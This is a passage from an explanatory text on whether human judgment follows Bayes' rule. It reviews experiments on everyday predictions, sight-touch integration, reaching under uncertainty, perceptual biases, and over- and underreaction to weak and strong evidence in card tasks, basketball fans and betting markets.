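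The argument works only if people sample their answers from the posterior. Someone who knew the distribution of life spans perfectly but always gave the median of the posterior would never predict a life much shorter than 70 years, although on the figures above more than a third of men die before that age. Her answers would be too close together to reveal her prior.

Under the two-memory model, the chain usually gets stuck on one number instead. Suppose Dora's first question is about a man of 96, and she answers 125. The computer picks an age below 125, perhaps 80, and she answers 88. It then picks one below 88, perhaps 52, and she answers 74. From then on no question can exceed 74, so she answers 74 every time. Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated thousands of such chains. After ten rounds, 77% of the chains about film earnings were stuck on one number, as were 94% to 100% of those about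 each of the other topics.

### Results from 35 people

The experiment had 35 participants, 17 from the University of Western Australia and 18 from the University of Louisiana. Each answered 160 questions, 20 on each of eight topics, in a random order that mixed the topics. The topics were those of the 2006 study except terms in the House of Representatives, which few Australians would know about. Lewandowsky and colleagues left the length of marriages out of the main analysis because it differs between Australia and the United States, and time on hold because its true distribution was unknown.

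After one to four rounds, depending on the topic, people who had begun with different numbers no longer gave reliably different answers. This test could easily have missed a real difference, because only about seven people began with each number and the threshold for calling a difference reliable was strict. The main analysis used only the last ten rounds, which gave the chains more time to settle.

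| Quantity | Misfit of the Bayesian model | Misfit of the two-memory model | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film earnings | $34.6 million | $125.2 million | 0.86 | 1 of 35 |
| Poem lengths | 3.6 lines | 2.9 lines | 0.65 | 3 of 35 |
| Life spans | 7.4 years | 6.4 years | 0.22 | 9 of 35 |
| Reigns of pharaohs | 3.3 years | 16.9 years | 0.82 | 3 of 35 |
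| Film running times | 10.7 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 0.13 | 16 of 35 |
| Baking times | 7.0 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 0.22 | 5 of 35 |

The misfit is the typical distance between the distribution of people's answers and the distribution a model predicts. The Bayesian model had a smaller misfit on four quantities and a slightly larger one on poems and life spans. However, this comparison pools all 35 people, so the objection to the 2006 study applies here too.

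Each person's slope measures how much their prediction rises when the number in the question rises by one. The two-memory model predicts a slope of zero for almost everyone, but 34 of the 35 people had a positive slope for film earnings, and 32 did for poems and for pharaohs. The many flat lines for running times fit both models, because with a bell-shaped prior a good Bayesian also gives nearly the same answer until the number in the question approaches the average.

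This is strong evidence against a fixed pair of memories, but it doesn't show that each person followed the Bayesian curve. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether the slopes differed from zero and from the two-memory model's predictions, but reported no such test against the Bayesian slopes. With a power-law prior the slope should be greater than 1, and for films it should be about 1.5 if people give the median. The average slope for films was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.02, and the interval for poems ended at 0.81. The average line for films gives a total of about $52 million for a film that has earned $10 million and $130 million for one that has earned $100 million. The 2006 rule gives $15 million and $150 million. The individuals seem to have adjusted to the number in the question less than the rule requires, although a line through ten scattered answers is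 a crude summary, and a few very high answers to low numbers could flatten it.

The result also counts against other models with a small, fixed set of memories. If Dora chose at random between her two instances, she would give only two answers once the chain had settled. If she averaged the usable ones, she would again end up repeating a single number. But the experiment doesn't rule out that a person has a large store of memories and retrieves a few new ones for each question. If she discards values that are too small and favours the smaller of the rest in proportion to 1/T, her answers will look like draws from the posterior. This model belongs to a broader family of sampling models, in which people judge probabilities from a few remembered or imagined cases.

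Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that people seem to use the correct prior and sample from the posterior, but added that they could not observe the prior and the sampling separately. A mistaken prior combined with an unusual way of choosing answers could produce the same answers.

### Second guesses and bus stops

Separate evidence suggests that one person's answers vary as if drawn from a distribution. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Among the 255 people who guessed again immediately, the average squared error was 555 for first guesses, 638 for second guesses and 508 for the average of the two. Another 173 people made their second guess three weeks later. Their error was 542 for first guesses and 447 for the average of the two. The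 delay probably made the two guesses more independent, so their errors cancelled more often.

Later attempts to repeat the immediate version had mixed results. For *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) therefore registered their methods in advance. They recruited 484 psychology students for the immediate version and a separate group for the three-week version. Averaging helped in both groups.

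Averaging a person's first guess with a worse second guess can improve on the first. This could not happen if the first guess contained everything the person knew, so people know more than they express in one answer, as the sampling account implies. But averaging reduces random error of any kind, including errors in turning a firm belief into a number. The benefit therefore doesn't show that people hold a whole distribution in mind, let alone an accurate one.

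How accurately people know a distribution may depend on the topic. The Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus* describes a later iterated-learning study by Rachel Stephens and colleagues, who compared participants in Australia and China. The Australians were accurate about cakes. The Chinese participants, who are less familiar with baking, did better on the lengths of Beijing's 822 bus routes, but they still underestimated them, while the Australians overestimated them. In two follow-up experiments, Australians also underestimated public transport in their own city. Both groups did well on pharaohs, unlike the American students in 2006, whose predictions were too high.

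Stephens and colleagues suggested that people do best when they can retrieve a number directly. A passenger may take the same bus for years without counting the stops, but people often hear how long someone lived or how long a monarch reigned. If this is right, experience gives people a prior that matches the real distribution only when they notice the quantity as a number. People often report averages accurately but misjudge variability, according to *Are All Data Created Equal?*, and studies have produced conflicting results on whether people know the shape of a distribution. A person could therefore know what a typical film earns but misjudge how rare the biggest hits are.

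### Estimating the prior from the answers

A researcher who assumes a prior needs evidence that people hold it, as *Plinko* (2021) argues. Iterated learning experiments provide some. Tauber and colleagues (2017), who distinguished optimal from descriptive Bayesian models, reanalyzed data on everyday prediction. They used statistics to estimate people's priors from their answers instead of assuming that the priors matched real-world records.

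For example, if someone predicts a total of $52 million for a film that has earned $40 million so far, the multiplier is 1.3, and solving 2^(1/g) = 1.3 gives a g of about 2.6, compared with 1.7 in the records. This person would believe that huge hits are rarer than they are. If each person makes predictions from several starting values, a researcher can also check whether any single prior accounts for all of a person's answers, and can estimate a separate prior for each person.

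As with time on hold, a good fit then doesn't show that people had the right prior. Researchers have to test that separately by comparing the estimated prior with the records.

The estimated prior still depends on the model's other assumptions. A multiplier of 1.3 implies a g of 2.6 if people give the median and are equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. If they give the mean instead, the same multiplier implies a g of 4.3. If they realise that they usually hear about a film after it has earned most of its money, the true g of 1.7 would produce a multiplier of about 1.3. The same answer could come from someone who underestimates the biggest hits or from someone whose prior matches the true distribution and who has a better idea of when people hear about films. Asking people directly how much films usually earn, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked about the typical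 pharaoh's reign, would help to tell the two apart.

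## Seeing, touching and moving under uncertainty

Researchers who study predictions about films have to assume how people come across the earnings figures, and the best answer depends on that assumption. Experiments on perception can leave researchers much less room to choose their assumptions. A researcher can measure how precisely someone judges an object's size by sight alone and by touch alone, then calculate how that person should judge it with both. If the person's judgments match the calculation, nobody can object that the researcher chose the likelihood to fit them.

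### Combining two noisy measurements

Suppose a person looks at a block while gripping it between finger and thumb. It looks 58 mm tall but feels 53 mm tall. Over many attempts, estimates from each sense would scatter around the true height, with a standard deviation of 2 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch. The variances, the squares of these numbers, are 4 and 16.

A simple average of the two gives 55.5 mm, but it wastes the better measurement. Its variance is (4 + 16) / 4 = 5, so the person would do better to close their hand and trust their eyes. A weighted average can beat both senses. If the weight on sight is w and the two senses err independently, the variance is 4w² + 16(1 − w)². It is smallest when each sense has a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance:

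w = (1/σ_S²) / (1/σ_S² + 1/σ_T²),

where σ_S² is the variance of sight and σ_T² that of touch. Here w is 0.8, touch has the remaining 0.2, and the combined estimate is 57 mm. Its variance is

σ² = σ_S² σ_T² / (σ_S² + σ_T²) = 3.2,

which means a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm, slightly better than sight alone. In dim light, the standard deviation of sight might rise to 8 mm. The weights then swap, and the best estimate falls to 54 mm.

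Bayes' rule gives this result when the noise is bell-shaped and the prior favours no height over any other. A bell-shaped prior enters the formula like another measurement, with its own mean and variance. Someone who knows that such blocks are usually about 50 mm tall should therefore lower the estimate, and lower it more when the senses are noisier.

### Sight and touch

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested this formula on four people, who judged the height of a virtual raised bar about 55 mm tall. The participants saw the bar through stereo glasses as a pattern of dots standing out from a background, and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the index finger and thumb. The experimenters made the view less reliable by moving the dots randomly in depth.

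They first measured each sense alone. Participants saw or felt two bars in turn and chose the taller. By touch, they could reliably tell two bars apart when the heights differed by about 4.7 mm. By sight, they needed a difference of about 2.2 mm with a clear view and 11 mm with the heaviest noise. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations in the formula, so they determine the predicted weights before anyone uses both senses together. Sight should have a weight of about 0.8 when the view is clear and about 0.15 when it is noisiest.

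In the main experiment, participants both saw and felt the bars, and the seen and felt heights of one bar differed by up to 6 mm. If a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems equal to an ordinary bar of 57 mm, sight has a weight of five sixths. The measured weights were close to the predicted ones at all four noise levels. The noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so participants must have adjusted the weights within the second that each bar was present. They received no feedback, and none of them noticed that the seen and felt heights differed.

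The participants' thresholds with both senses were also close to the lower values that the formula predicts, which rules out a simpler strategy of switching between the senses. A person who relied on sight in 80% of trials and on touch in the rest would show the same average weighting, but would judge less consistently than someone using sight alone.

The formula also explains why people who grasp a square while viewing it through a lens that makes it look rectangular usually perceive a rectangle. Psychologists had taken this older finding as a sign that vision dominates touch, but Ernst and Banks could make either sense dominate by changing only the noise. *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch* (Helbig and Ernst, 2007) later extended the test from size to shape. Ernst and Banks's result covers only small conflicts. When two senses disagree strongly, a sensible observer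 may conclude that the signals come from different objects and ignore one sense.

### A hidden displacement of the hand

The bar experiment had no informative prior. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) gave people a new one to learn. Ten participants reached for a target 20 cm away without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the fingertip, but on every reach the computer shifted it sideways by a random distance, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1 cm to the right and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor appeared for a tenth of a second as a sharp dot, a small cloud of dots or a large cloud, or did not appear at all. Participants could then correct their aim during the rest of the reach. Each made 2,000 reaches, and the analysis used the last 1,000.

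Three strategies would produce different errors. People who trust what they see will correct the whole displacement on average, however blurred the cursor is. People who have learned a fixed rule for turning the seen position into a correction will correct the same share at every level of blur. They could not have learned a separate rule for each level, because they saw where the cursor landed only when the earlier feedback was sharp. Bayesians will move their estimate from the seen displacement towards 1 cm, and further when the view is worse.

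The participants behaved like the Bayesians. Without any feedback, they aimed 0.97 cm to the left of the target, almost exactly cancelling the average displacement. The regression results of Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, who reanalysed the data, give the size of the effect:

| Feedback halfway | Extra error per extra centimetre of displacement | Average error after a 2 cm displacement |
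|---|---|---|
| Sharp dot | 0.33 cm | 0.30 cm |
| Small cloud | 0.58 cm | 0.58 cm |
| Large cloud | 0.69 cm | 0.70 cm |
| None | 1.02 cm | 1.05 cm |

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sight and touch in one important respect, because Körding and Wolpert inferred visual noise from the same errors the model was meant to explain instead of measuring it separately. Their estimates of its standard deviation were 0.36, 0.67 and 0.8 cm for the three kinds of feedback. The theory predicted only the pattern in advance, namely that errors would grow with blur and vanish when the displacement was 1 cm. Körding and Wolpert described the match as qualitative and acknowledged that a quantitative proof of optimality would need a direct measure of sensory noise.

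They also tested six new participants with a two-peaked prior, in which displacements clustered around two values 4 cm apart, one on each side. With this prior, the best correction is not a straight-line function of the displacement, and the participants' corrections curved as predicted. A separation of 4.8 cm best explained their behaviour, so the participants had apparently learned more than the average displacement.

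Duffy and colleagues rejected the Bayesian interpretation on two grounds. One was their argument that people were less sensitive to the sharp dot than to the clouds, because the cursor's final position followed the feedback more closely when the feedback was blurred. But someone who uses the feedback fully steers the cursor back to the target, so its final position doesn't depend on the feedback. The closer link therefore means that people corrected less when the feedback was blurred, which agrees with the original conclusion.

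Duffy and colleagues' other objection is stronger. On reaches without feedback, people's aim shifted by 0.29 cm for every centimetre of the last displacement they had seen. Someone who had learned a fixed distribution should ignore a single recent example, so Duffy and colleagues concluded that people had a recency bias and had not learned the mean. But their test for the mean was very weak. A running average hardly changes after a thousand reaches, and the standard error of its estimated influence was about 0.9, too large to distinguish no influence from full influence. If people had simply repeated the last displacement, their aim would have shifted by 1 cm per centimetre instead of 0.29. The results are consistent with people keeping an average but giving recent examples extra weight.

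### Where perception falls short

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed eight classes of perceptual task and found departures from the optimal answer in almost all of them. Some involved combining sources of information, the skill that the bar experiment tested. When people located an object by sight and sound, they treated sight as more reliable than it was. In several other experiments, people judged no better with two sources of information than with one. Children do not combine information from different senses optimally until they are about ten. Such failures may be underreported, since researchers usually expect optimal combination and may not publish or emphasise the exceptions.

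People also make errors when deciding how to respond to what they perceive. They usually spend too long on quick decisions, losing a lot of time for a little more accuracy. Yet trained doctors and airport screeners, for whom avoiding misses matters more than almost anything else, stop searching too soon and miss too many rare targets. People also tend to be overconfident about difficult perceptual judgments and underconfident about easy ones.

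Group averages can hide individual errors here, as they can in predictions of life spans. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern leaned clockwise or anticlockwise. Bias in such tasks is usually small when averaged across people, but 57 of the 68 sessions showed a reliable preference for one answer over the other.

Some of these failures can be explained without rejecting the combination rule. In one experiment, people judged the slant of a surface by running a single finger over it, which they rarely do in daily life, so they may not have known how reliable that sensation was. People in other experiments may have cared about something besides accuracy, such as saving time. Rahnev and Denison regard this flexibility in explaining failures as a reason to stop asking whether perception is optimal. A mathematical result guarantees that,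 for any likelihood, penalty for errors and decision rule, some prior makes the behaviour optimal. They recommend that researchers specify all four parts and test each one, instead of choosing three so that the fourth still holds.

### Biases that point away from the prior

A line tilted slightly away from vertical looks more tilted than it is. A simple Bayesian account predicts the opposite bias, because vertical and horizontal edges are especially common in the environment, and a prior that matches these frequencies should pull the perceived tilt towards vertical.

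*A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* (Wei and Stocker, 2015) traces the bias to how the brain first records tilt. According to the efficient-coding hypothesis, the nervous system devotes more resources to common stimuli and so records them more precisely. This uneven precision makes the likelihood lopsided.

An invented scale shows how an observer can use the right prior, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still see a line as tilted further from vertical than it is. Suppose that the brain records tilt at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which stand for 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 degrees from vertical. The steps are finest near vertical, where lines are most common, so that a line is equally likely to belong at any position. Noise moves each reading up or down by one position, with equal probability. A line tilted by 4 degrees belongs at position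 2, so it produces a reading of 1 or 3. A reading of 1 could come from a tilt of 0 or 4 degrees, so the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 2 degrees. A reading of 3 could come from 4 or 16 degrees, which gives an estimate of 10. Over many viewings, the line looks tilted by 6 degrees on average instead of 4.

The theory also predicts that internal and external noise affect estimates differently. A brief glimpse adds internal noise because neurons have time for only a few spikes, as Stocker explained in Medical Xpress' *New theory about how the brain decodes sensory information* (2015). This noise acts on the uneven scale and pushes estimates away from vertical. External noise is random variation in the picture itself. It is symmetrical in degrees, so it doesn't add to the lopsidedness, and the prior's pull towards vertical has more influence. Wei and Stocker found that published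 data on perceived tilt, and on the fineness of striped patterns, agreed with both predictions. Their earlier paper, *Efficient Coding Provides a Direct Link Between Prior and Likelihood*, also showed that the theory predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to different tilts.

This Bayesian model allows biases in both directions, but it has less freedom than most to fit any result, because the same environmental statistics determine both the prior and the likelihood. Modellers must still make some choices, including what the code is supposed to optimise, and these affect which of the two opposing biases is larger.

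In the size-weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although people have learned that small things are usually lighter. Rahnev and Denison listed it among the illusions that are difficult to reconcile with optimal perception. Bays (*Visual-haptic weight illusions are explained by efficient coding*, 2024) argues that it results from a code adapted to the correlation between size and weight in everyday objects.

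### Jumps and drifts

People gave extra weight to recent displacements of the cursor, which was a mistake because the distribution of displacements never changed. The extra weight would have been sensible if the distribution had been changing, and the best amount depends on how it changes.

In an online game, a star at the centre of a ring sent out beams one at a time, and 60 players each placed a paddle on the ring to catch the next one. For half the players, the average direction of the beams occasionally jumped to a new value. For the other half, it drifted every turn, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. The beams also scattered around the average, by 10 degrees in some periods and 30 in others.

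When the average drifts, the best response to a miss follows the same weighting formula, with the player's previous estimate and the newest beam in place of the two senses. After several turns with a scatter of 10 degrees, the previous estimate has a variance of 300 and the beam a variance of 100. The beam's weight is 0.75, so the player should move the paddle three quarters of the way towards it. With a scatter of 30 degrees, the weight falls to about 0.39. These weights don't depend on the size of the miss, but they should when the average can jump. A beam that lands 20 degrees away is then probably scatter, and the player should move only a little. One that lands 100 degrees away almost certainly means that the average has jumped, so the player should move nearly the whole way.

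Players roughly matched their adjustments to the world they were in. In the jumping world, a model based on jumps described all 30 players' adjustments better than a model based on drift. In the drifting world, it did so for only three of the 30. Players also responded to the scatter. They could choose a wide paddle, which earned fewer points per catch, and they used it on 49% of turns when the scatter was large and 18% when it was small. The ideal player would have used it on 63% and 12% of turns, so people adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

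Players learned from the instructions whether to expect jumps or drift, but not how often the jumps would come or how large the changes would be. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the right model of change once they know which one applies, but not that they can work out which one applies from the beams alone.

### How much of the distribution people keep

How close people's answers come to optimal doesn't prove whether they can hold a whole probability distribution in mind. In an earlier experiment by Yeon and Rahnev, people glimpsed an array of coloured circles and tried to pick the most common colour. Their choices suggested that they retained only the colour that seemed most common. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) suspected that the task had encouraged this, since the most common colour was always among the possible answers.

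The experiment had three versions, with 30 people in each. Every array had 49 circles in four colours and stayed on the screen for half a second. Participants learned which colours to compare only after the array had disappeared, and some questions left out the most common colour. A person who remembered only that white was the most common would have to guess when asked to choose between green and red.

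In the first version, the other three colours were equally common, and the data did not clearly favour any account. In the second, the arrays had 20, 17, 9 and 3 circles of the four colours, and people behaved as if they retained the two most common, which was enough to answer nearly every question. In the third, half of the questions compared the two rarest colours, and a model that retains information about all four colours fitted far better than the simpler ones. Lee and colleagues concluded that people keep as much detail as is useful for the task, a resource-rational strategy that saves effort when a rough impression is enough. The third version also used different arrays and participants, so the questions were not the only difference. Still, it shows that perception is not limited to retaining a single colour.

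### From perception to word problems

Success in these tasks doesn't imply that people reason equally well about probabilities in words. The brain may weight the senses correctly without calculating anything that a person could consciously use. Ernst and Banks described how this could work if some neurons respond most strongly to particular seen heights and others to particular felt heights. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity across the first group, and a noisy view produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the two groups' patterns of activity, the combined peak automatically falls nearer the sharper one. By contrast, a patient who reads that a test has a 9.6% false-positive rate gets the reliability of the evidence as a number and has to know how to use it.

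People can also learn through practice in a movement task, but not in a word problem that they read and answer once. Körding and Wolpert's participants made a thousand reaches before the analysis began. They learned the distribution of displacements but could not have described it, since all of them said afterwards that they had been unaware of any displacement.

People often give base rates too little weight in perceptual tasks, too. In several experiments, researchers told participants before each trial how probable each of two stimuli was. Rahnev and Denison report that participants shifted their judgments towards the more probable stimulus, but by less than Bayes' rule requires. Most studies find the same shortfall when people have to learn the base rate over a long series of trials, so experience alone doesn't guarantee that they will give it enough weight.

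## Revising beliefs on weak and strong evidence

In the bookbag task, the experimenter states the prior and the likelihoods, so critics can't object, as they did with films and poems, that the researcher assumed the wrong likelihood. Dozens of experiments with chips, balls or cards followed the early ones by Edwards and his student Larry Phillips. Most found underinference, in which people treat evidence as weaker than it is.

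### Underinference in the urn tasks

One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips with replacement, getting eight red and four blue. By Bayes' rule, the bag is 97% likely to be the mostly red one. Edwards reported that most people's intuitive answer is 70% or 80%. A single red chip would justify 70%, so people who give that answer revise their beliefs after twelve chips only as much as they should after one.

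The economist David Grether introduced a regression in 1980 that measures such errors. Taking logarithms turns the odds form of Bayes' rule into a sum, and each part of the sum then gets its own weight:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds.

A Bayesian has c = 1 and d = 1. A c below 1 means underinference, a c above 1 means overinference, and a d below 1 means base-rate neglect. If the two bags are equally likely at the start, the log prior odds are zero, so any error must come from c. For the twelve chips, an answer of 70% implies a c of 0.25, and an answer of 80% implies 0.41.

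*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) combined results from 16 papers that used two bags with mirror-image contents. When the bags were equally likely, the slope relating people's log odds to the correct log odds was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. People came much closer to the correct odds after a single draw, when the slope averaged 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. They fell further short of the correct odds as the number of draws increased and as the contents of the bags became more different.

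People judge larger samples less accurately because they attend mainly to proportions. In 1972, Kahneman and Tversky described two decks, one with two thirds of its cards marked X and the other with one third. Some participants read that a sample had 4 Xs out of 6 cards, others that it had 8 out of 12 or 40 out of 60. The correct probabilities that the sample came from the first deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, because the odds depend only on how many more Xs than other cards it contains. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. Benjamin found a less extreme version of this error in the combined data. When a sample doubles in size with the same proportions, the log odds should double, but people's log odds grew by only about a third.

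Practice with feedback has not clearly corrected underinference. In a 1975 experiment, Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the underinference disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But when the same participants tried a new problem that untrained people usually get right, they overinferred. They had apparently learned to give more extreme answers without learning to judge the evidence.

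### Underweighting both the evidence and the prior

Edwards found that people give too little weight to the evidence, while Kahneman and Tversky found that they give too little to the prior. These findings seem to conflict only if we assume that more weight on one means less on the other. Grether's equation gives each a separate weight, and Benjamin found that both weights are usually too low. The weight on the prior, d, averaged about 0.60, compared with 1 under Bayes' rule.

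Someone who underweights both the evidence and the prior can appear to overreact. When the experimenter picks the mostly red bag only one time in ten, a red chip should raise the probability of that bag from 10% to 21%. A person with a c of 0.7 and a d of 0.6 answers 33%. Her estimate rises about twice as much as it should, even though she underweighted the chip, because she also underweighted the low prior.

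The low weight on the prior also matters when evidence arrives in stages. If she updates after every chip, each answer becomes the prior for the next one, so she discounts the earlier evidence it contains. After two chips, the second has a weight of 0.7 but the first has only 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Her answer then depends on the order of the chips, which it would not under Bayes' rule. The experiments suggest that people do update in stages. In one experiment, participants who saw ten draws one at a time ended with a different belief from those who saw the same ten in twos or fives.

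### Weak cards and strong cards

Nearly all of this research used fairly strong evidence. In the experiments Benjamin reviewed that used one draw and mirror-image bags, the more common colour made up at least 60% of each bag. There were hints that weaker evidence might have the opposite effect. In 1992, Griffin and Tversky asked people to distinguish a source that produced a given result 60% of the time from one that produced it 50% of the time. After ten such results in twelve draws, the median estimate of the probability that they came from the 60% source was 85%, while the correct probability was 80%.

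In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested a much wider range. Their 500 online participants saw one card from a green or a purple deck, each equally likely, and gave the probability that it came from each deck. Spades were more common in one deck, and diamonds were more common by the same amount in the other. The more common suit made up between 50.5% and 95.3% of the deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the shares awkward to calculate and gave participants no obvious number to repeat.

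The researchers measured signal strength, S, as the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A card from a suit that makes up 90% of one deck and 10% of the other has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a strength of 2.20. Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and moved further for stronger cards, but the differences were too small. The curve that best fitted the answers was

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76.

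For the 90% card, 2.20^0.76 is about 1.82, and multiplying by 0.88 gives 1.60. Converting back from log odds, belief moves from 50% to about 83% instead of 90%. For a 52% card, the true strength is 0.08 and the perceived strength is 0.13, so belief moves to about 53%. The curve gives these values across the range:

| Correct probability after one card | True strength | Perceived strength | Belief according to the curve |
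|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 56% |
| 64% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 68% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 83% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 | 88% |

People overinferred from cards weaker than about 64% and underinferred from stronger ones. The error for the 52% card was only one percentage point, but it means people moved their beliefs about 60% too far. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they really were, and the strongest cards as only about two thirds as strong as they really were.

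When the two decks were identical and the card carried no information, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%. This suggests that people didn't move too far on weak cards simply because they felt they ought to give some other answer. The pattern held in a second experiment, in which another 500 people were given starting probabilities of one quarter, one third and one half. That result also counts against the idea that people were just rounding away from 50%. Allowing for base-rate neglect hardly changed the pattern.

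### Shrinking an uncertain estimate

Someone who hears that a new poll favours a candidate knows that the candidate's chances have risen, but may not know by how much. If she can't judge the strength of any poll, the best she can do is change her estimate by the same moderate amount each time, which is too much for a weak poll and too little for a strong one.

Most people can make a rough estimate of strength, and Augenblick and colleagues assumed that they know it is rough. A person then compromises between her estimate and the strength she would expect of a typical signal. If both the strengths and her errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the best weight on her own estimate is

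β = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_e²),

where σ_S² is the variance of the strengths she expects to meet and σ_e² is the variance of her errors. This is the same formula that describes how people combine sight and touch, with her expectations in place of one of the senses. On average, her perceived strength is then k × S^β, where k depends on the typical strength and on the two variances. The card experiment gave a β of 0.76, as if the variance of people's errors were about a third of the variance of the strengths.

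The argument doesn't depend on the bell curves, which only simplify the formula. People will overinfer from weak signals and underinfer from strong ones if their estimates of signal strength are right on average, tend to be higher for stronger signals, and move them only part of the way from the strength they expected. They must also notice the signal and know which hypothesis it supports, since someone who ignores a weak signal will underreact to it.

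On this account, people are biased compared with someone who can calculate the strength of the evidence exactly, but they are making sensible use of an imperfect estimate. The account also predicts that people with less precise estimates will be more biased. In the card experiments, the bias was larger among people whose answers were more erratic, among people who scored lower on a short test of reflective thinking, and in earlier rounds. It also tended to be larger among people who felt less certain of their answers, though that link was weaker. These comparisons fit the account, but none of them directly measures how precise a person's estimates were.

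### Basketball fans

The card tasks resemble a mathematics test, so Augenblick and colleagues also recruited 500 Americans who followed professional basketball. The fans read about a game between two unnamed teams, including the score, the time left and which team had the ball. The researchers told them the leading team's probability of winning, then described the next four possessions. After each basket or miss, the fans gave a new probability. The researchers compared these answers with those from a sports website's calculator, which estimates the chance of winning from the records of past games.

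A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about the winner than one in the first quarter. The fans knew this, but they underestimated the difference. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it, switching from overweighting to underweighting around the third quarter. They relied on their own knowledge of the game rather than stated likelihoods, so the bias isn't confined to problems with awkward numbers. Familiarity with a subject evidently doesn't guarantee accurate updating, even though it helped people predict life spans.

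The fitted curve was flatter than for cards, with a β of 0.41 and a k of 0.40. These values put the switch from overinference to underinference at a strength of about 0.21, compared with 0.58 for cards. News that would raise a belief from 50% to 60% has a strength of 0.41, so the two curves imply slight overinference if it comes from a card and underinference if it comes from a basket. This is reasonable if people shrink their estimates of strength towards the strength typical of the setting, but the theory doesn't specify that typical strength in advance, so its prediction of where the switch will occur is less certain than its prediction that there will be one.

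### Bets and stock options

Researchers who study a betting market can't calculate the correct probability, because they don't know everything the bettors know. Augenblick and colleagues used a test that doesn't require that probability. It is based on an earlier result by Augenblick and the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that a Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, exactly as much as her uncertainty falls.

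The test measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. Let p be today's belief and q tomorrow's. A Bayesian can't expect her belief to change in a particular direction, since she would then have changed it already, so the average of q is p. It follows that

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²,

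and the average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), comes to the same amount.

The two-bag example shows what happens when someone breaks the rule. Three people each see one chip before the experimenter opens the bag. All three start at 50% and end up certain, so each person's uncertainty falls by 0.25.

| Belief after a red chip | Average movement from the chip | Average movement when the bag is opened | Total |
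|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underinference) | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 70% (Bayes' rule) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 80% (overinference) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Someone who overinfers changes her beliefs too much in total because she often reverses part of an earlier change. If a belief in a market rises by three percentage points and then falls by three, movement (the sum of the squared changes) is 0.0018, but uncertainty has not fallen. If this happens regularly, traders are reacting to news that contains very little information.

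The researchers applied the test to more than 5 million transactions on a betting exchange between 2006 and 2014, covering about 260,000 soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football games. They also studied options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1996 to 2018. An option's payoff depends on the value of the index on a fixed date, so the researchers could compare options with different thresholds to calculate the probability that market prices implied for each range of values.

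Signal strength isn't directly visible in these markets either, so the study used the time left before the result as a substitute, since news is usually more informative as the result approaches. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little later, although in hockey the movement did not stay below the benchmark until the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, much as it had among the fans. Option prices kept moving back and forth months before the final date, when uncertainty was hardly falling. This excess movement disappeared about ten trading days before that date.

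If traders were Bayesian, each extra unit of uncertainty reduction should come with one extra unit of movement. It actually came with 0.81 to 0.95 units in the five sports and 0.68 for options, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' dislike of risk. The errors in sports betting were therefore fairly small.

Market traders face high stakes, but market data can't isolate inference as the card experiment did. Prices reflect the beliefs of the traders who set them, which may differ from most people's, and base-rate neglect also produces excess movement. The case for the theory is that the same reversal appears in four settings with different weaknesses.

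### Uncertainty and complexity

Enke and Graeber's 2023 theory of cognitive uncertainty is also based on people's doubts about their own reasoning. In their model, people who are unsure what to make of new information stay closer to their prior, so they underinfer on average. In the other theory, people who are unsure instead respond more as they would to a signal of ordinary strength.

The accounts of Enke and Graeber and of Augenblick and colleagues differ on weak evidence. If people always retreated towards the prior, a card that justified a 52% belief would move them to less than 52%, but they moved to about 53%. Enke and Graeber's experiments didn't include signals this weak. Their account may still be right when people don't know which way the evidence points, as when a patient can't tell whether an unfamiliar test result is good or bad. Augenblick and colleagues also predict underinference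 in that case.

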